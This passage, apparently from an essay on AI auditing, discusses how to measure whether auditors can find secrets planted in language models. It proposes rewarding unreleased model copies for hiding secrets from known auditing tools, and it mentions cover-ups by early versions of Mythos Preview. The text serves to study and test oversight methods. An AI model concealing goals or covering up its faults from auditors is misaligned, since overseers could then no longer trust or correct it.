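With ten models, *p* is about 74%, so a perfect record could come from a method that misses a quarter of secrets. Supporting a detection rate of 95% would take 59 models without a miss, and supporting one of 99% would take 299. The auditors would also have to examine some models with no secret, without knowing which, because otherwise they could get a perfect record by accusing every model.

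To turn this into a warning sign about capability, developers could plant the same secrets in several generations of models and see whether auditors find fewer of them in the stronger ones. They could also tell copies that they never release which tools the auditors would use, and reward those copies for keeping the secrets hidden. If detection fell sharply only in the rewarded copies, developers would know that their tools depended on being kept out of training. If it also fell in the models without that reward, greater capability alone might be making secrets harder to find.

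A closer substitute for a natural secret would be a fault that arose in ordinary training and that developers discovered in some other way, like the cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview. Auditors who hadn't heard about the fault could search for it in a saved copy of the model. But developers have few such faults to offer, and only ones that somebody has already caught.
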